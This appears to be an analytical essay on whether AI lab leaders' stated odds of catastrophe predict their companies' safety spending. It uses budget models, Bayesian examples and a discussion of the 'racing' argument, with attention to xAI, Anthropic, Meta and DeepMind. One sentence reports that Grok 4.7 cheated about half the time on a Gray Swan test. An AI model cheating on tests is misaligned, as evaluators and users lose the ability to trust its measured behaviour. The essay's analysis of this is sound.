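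AI companies' paid advertising is also a problem for the view that warnings of catastrophe are branding. Serazio has studied more than 70 recent AI commercials, and the themes he reports include efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Other advertisements show AI organising a book club or helping with a eulogy. If warnings of extinction attracted subscribers, one might expect the advertisements to hint at the risk. Anthropic's prospectus, which is written for investors, plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, in thezvi's reading.

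Alexander's evidence is strong against the claim that the leaders made up the danger, but much weaker as evidence about budgets. Even when a leader is sincere, marketing can influence which safety projects the company publicizes.

Safety work that a company keeps private, such as giving chips to unpublished alignment experiments, would best reveal its leader's beliefs because it can't win customers. But outsiders can't see that work. An audited figure for the computing power used for safety would help, though companies that had to publish one would have a reason to make it look good.

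Anthropic's handling of one model in April 2026 shows how hard it is to tell sincerity from marketing. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview but did not plan to release the model to the public, because it was so good at finding ways into computer systems. Instead, Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. This meant giving up sales, which a sincere leader would accept, but announcing that its newest model was too powerful to sell was also a strong advertisement for the company.

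### If there is no link

The five companies come close to showing no link, since the weak positive correlation between stated odds and safety grades disappears if Musk ranks above Amodei. The leaders may not mean their numbers, but sincere leaders could also show no link, as four do in the budget model with the same invented values of *L*, *a* and *c* as before.

| Odds before safety work | Part of the risk in the company's hands | Best safety share |
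|---|---|---|
| 25% | One fifth | 6.9% |
| 20% | Half | 13.9% |
| 10% | All | 13.9% |
| 5% | All | 6.9% |

The rank correlation between the stated odds and the safety shares in this table is zero, even though all four leaders believe the odds they state, control their budgets and choose the best share for their beliefs. They differ in how much of the danger they think their own company can reduce.

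Poor data can also hide a link. Suppose our measure misclassifies 30% of big spenders as small and 30% of small spenders as big. With the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, 54 of the 100 sincere leaders and 42 of the 100 insincere ones would appear to spend a lot. The chance that a leader is sincere would then be 56% given apparent high spending and 44% given apparent low spending, almost the same as in the branding example. Staff counts from LinkedIn profiles may be wrong more than 30% of the time, and the evidence on computing power is worse.

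Better data would help distinguish these explanations. If poor measurement is hiding a link, the link should appear as the figures improve. If leaders are insincere, there should be no link even with perfect figures, and even among leaders who control their companies. Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg have the firmest control of the five, but three companies are too few to test this.

Leaders who believe in the danger but lack control can be expected to show their belief in other ways. They might argue with colleagues, ask governments for rules that would bind their own employer, or resign. Amodei fought over safety at OpenAI, then left with several colleagues to start Anthropic. Hassabis stayed at Google. That doesn't mean he is less sincere, since he may have thought he could do more good there, but his behaviour is weaker evidence of what he believes.

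If leaders' stated odds don't predict safety spending, that is weak evidence that the leaders are insincere. It is a better reason not to use the odds to judge which companies are careful, because customers and regulators can stop relying on them without knowing why they don't predict spending.

### If the link is reversed

If the link were reversed, the leaders who sound most worried would spend the least on safety. The five companies don't show this pattern overall, but xAI fits it. Musk puts the odds of annihilation at up to 20%, and his company's safety team reportedly has two or three people. OpenAI's safety team was about the same size when Amodei described it in 2017, and OpenAI was then a small non-profit.

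Insincerity is the simplest explanation, and it has some support, since Musk's warnings have often been useful to him, most recently in court against Altman. In Jacobin, Seymour cites Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* for a remark Musk made in OpenAI's early days, that climate change wouldn't kill everyone but AI could make humanity extinct. Seymour counts this as hype for a company Musk was funding. But Musk's warnings go back to 2014, before OpenAI existed and nine years before he founded xAI. If he were pretending, he would have had to keep it up for a very long time, with little to gain for most of it.

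Musk's belief that a truth-seeking AI will be safe explains the small team better, because it accounts for both the warnings and the lack of alignment researchers. Its weakness is that xAI doesn't seem to be doing well by this standard either, since Grok 4.7 cheated about half the time on Gray Swan's test. Musk could reply that curiosity about the universe is different from honesty in a programming test, though it is hard to see how he would check for that curiosity without also testing for something like honesty.

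#### The argument for racing

Many people ask why anyone would build something they think might kill everybody. People in the industry usually answer that someone will build it anyway, so it had better be someone careful. Seymour, in Jacobin, traces this reasoning to the founding of OpenAI in 2015, when fear of AI was part of the case for competing with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. According to openparliament.ca, Krueger told the Canadian committee that the heads of the labs are desperate because they think they are a few years from building something that scares them, and that they would like somebody to step in and stop the race.

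A leader who truthfully puts the odds of catastrophe at about one in four could still logically spend every spare dollar on a bigger model, if they believe their lab is more careful than its rivals. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful lab builds superintelligence first and 30% if a careless one does. If the careful lab has a 20% chance of being first, the overall risk is 26%. If it races harder and raises that chance to 50%, the risk falls to 20%.

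But a careful lab that races can also make the race more dangerous. If its rivals speed up in response and everyone takes less care, the risk might rise by five points at both kinds of lab. The overall risk is then 25%, only one point lower than if the careful lab had not raced. If the risk at both rises by seven points instead, the overall risk is 27%, and the careful lab would have done more good by not racing.

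Krueger thinks the leaders' mistake is to assume that nobody can stop the race. He told the committee that advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them, so governments could slow everyone down by controlling access to both. If he is right, a leader who believes in the danger should work to get such controls. Amodei's old hope that labs would cooperate, which Alexander dates to 2017, is closer to this view than to racing. But according to thezvi, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

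The argument for racing is a poor defence of xAI in particular. It works only for a lab that is safer than the ones it would beat, and xAI has the lowest safety grade of the five companies. Keeping its safety team tiny doesn't make xAI much faster either. SpaceX also rents chips to Anthropic, and the L.A. Times puts Anthropic's total commitments to SpaceX's AI subsidiary at $120.5 billion. Renting that much capacity to a leading rival is strange for someone who believes humanity's survival depends on beating it.

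In the budget model, spending nothing is the right choice for a leader who puts the odds of catastrophe at 20% only if the company controls an eighth of the risk or less. Musk may believe that xAI, which has often trailed the leading labs, has about that small a share. He would then be sincere, but his warnings would mostly be about other companies' models.

Musk probably thinks AI could kill everyone. If his long record of warnings made us 80% confident of that, his lack of a conventional safety team should lower our confidence to about 70%. Either he doubts that such a team would prevent the catastrophe, or he doesn't care enough to build one. It is hard to tell which from outside, and his sincerity doesn't benefit Grok's customers in either case.

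### Low stated odds and real safety work

Meta delayed a model over safety concerns in 2026, although Zuckerberg has never given odds of catastrophe and has mocked people who predict doom. A leader who says the danger is small but still spends money to reduce it might be doing what laws and customers require. Most of the safety work at a company like Meta would make sense even if its leader put the odds of catastrophe at zero.

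A leader's stated odds might also be low because safety work has reduced the risk. In the model, for example, one leader started at 10%, took charge of the whole problem and got the odds down to 2.5%. Aviation executives rarely sound frightened of crashes, and airlines spend a great deal on preventing them. On this reading, a leader who states low odds and spends heavily on safety would be neither complacent nor dishonest. But the reading depends on the safety work being good enough to justify the confidence, and outside reviewers found no explicit strategy for controlling very advanced AI at any of the three labs with the best grades.

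A leader who plays down the danger but spends heavily on safety may be more worried than he admits. Chief executives have reasons to exaggerate the danger, but they also have reasons to understate it, since frightening people can alarm investors and invite regulation. Suppose we think it equally likely that such a leader believes what he says or is privately worried. If high spending has probability 0.6 for the worried leader and 0.3 for the calm one, seeing it raises the chance that he is hiding his worry to 67%. A large safety budget would therefore be evidence that Amodei is sincere in warning of catastrophe, but evidence against Zuckerberg's sincerity in playing down the danger.

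The argument is weak for Meta, because a single delayed model isn't high spending and nobody has published a count of its safety staff. It doesn't apply to Google DeepMind, despite the lab's 40 safety papers since 2023, because Hassabis hasn't claimed that the risk is low. He said only that it was non-zero and probably non-negligible.
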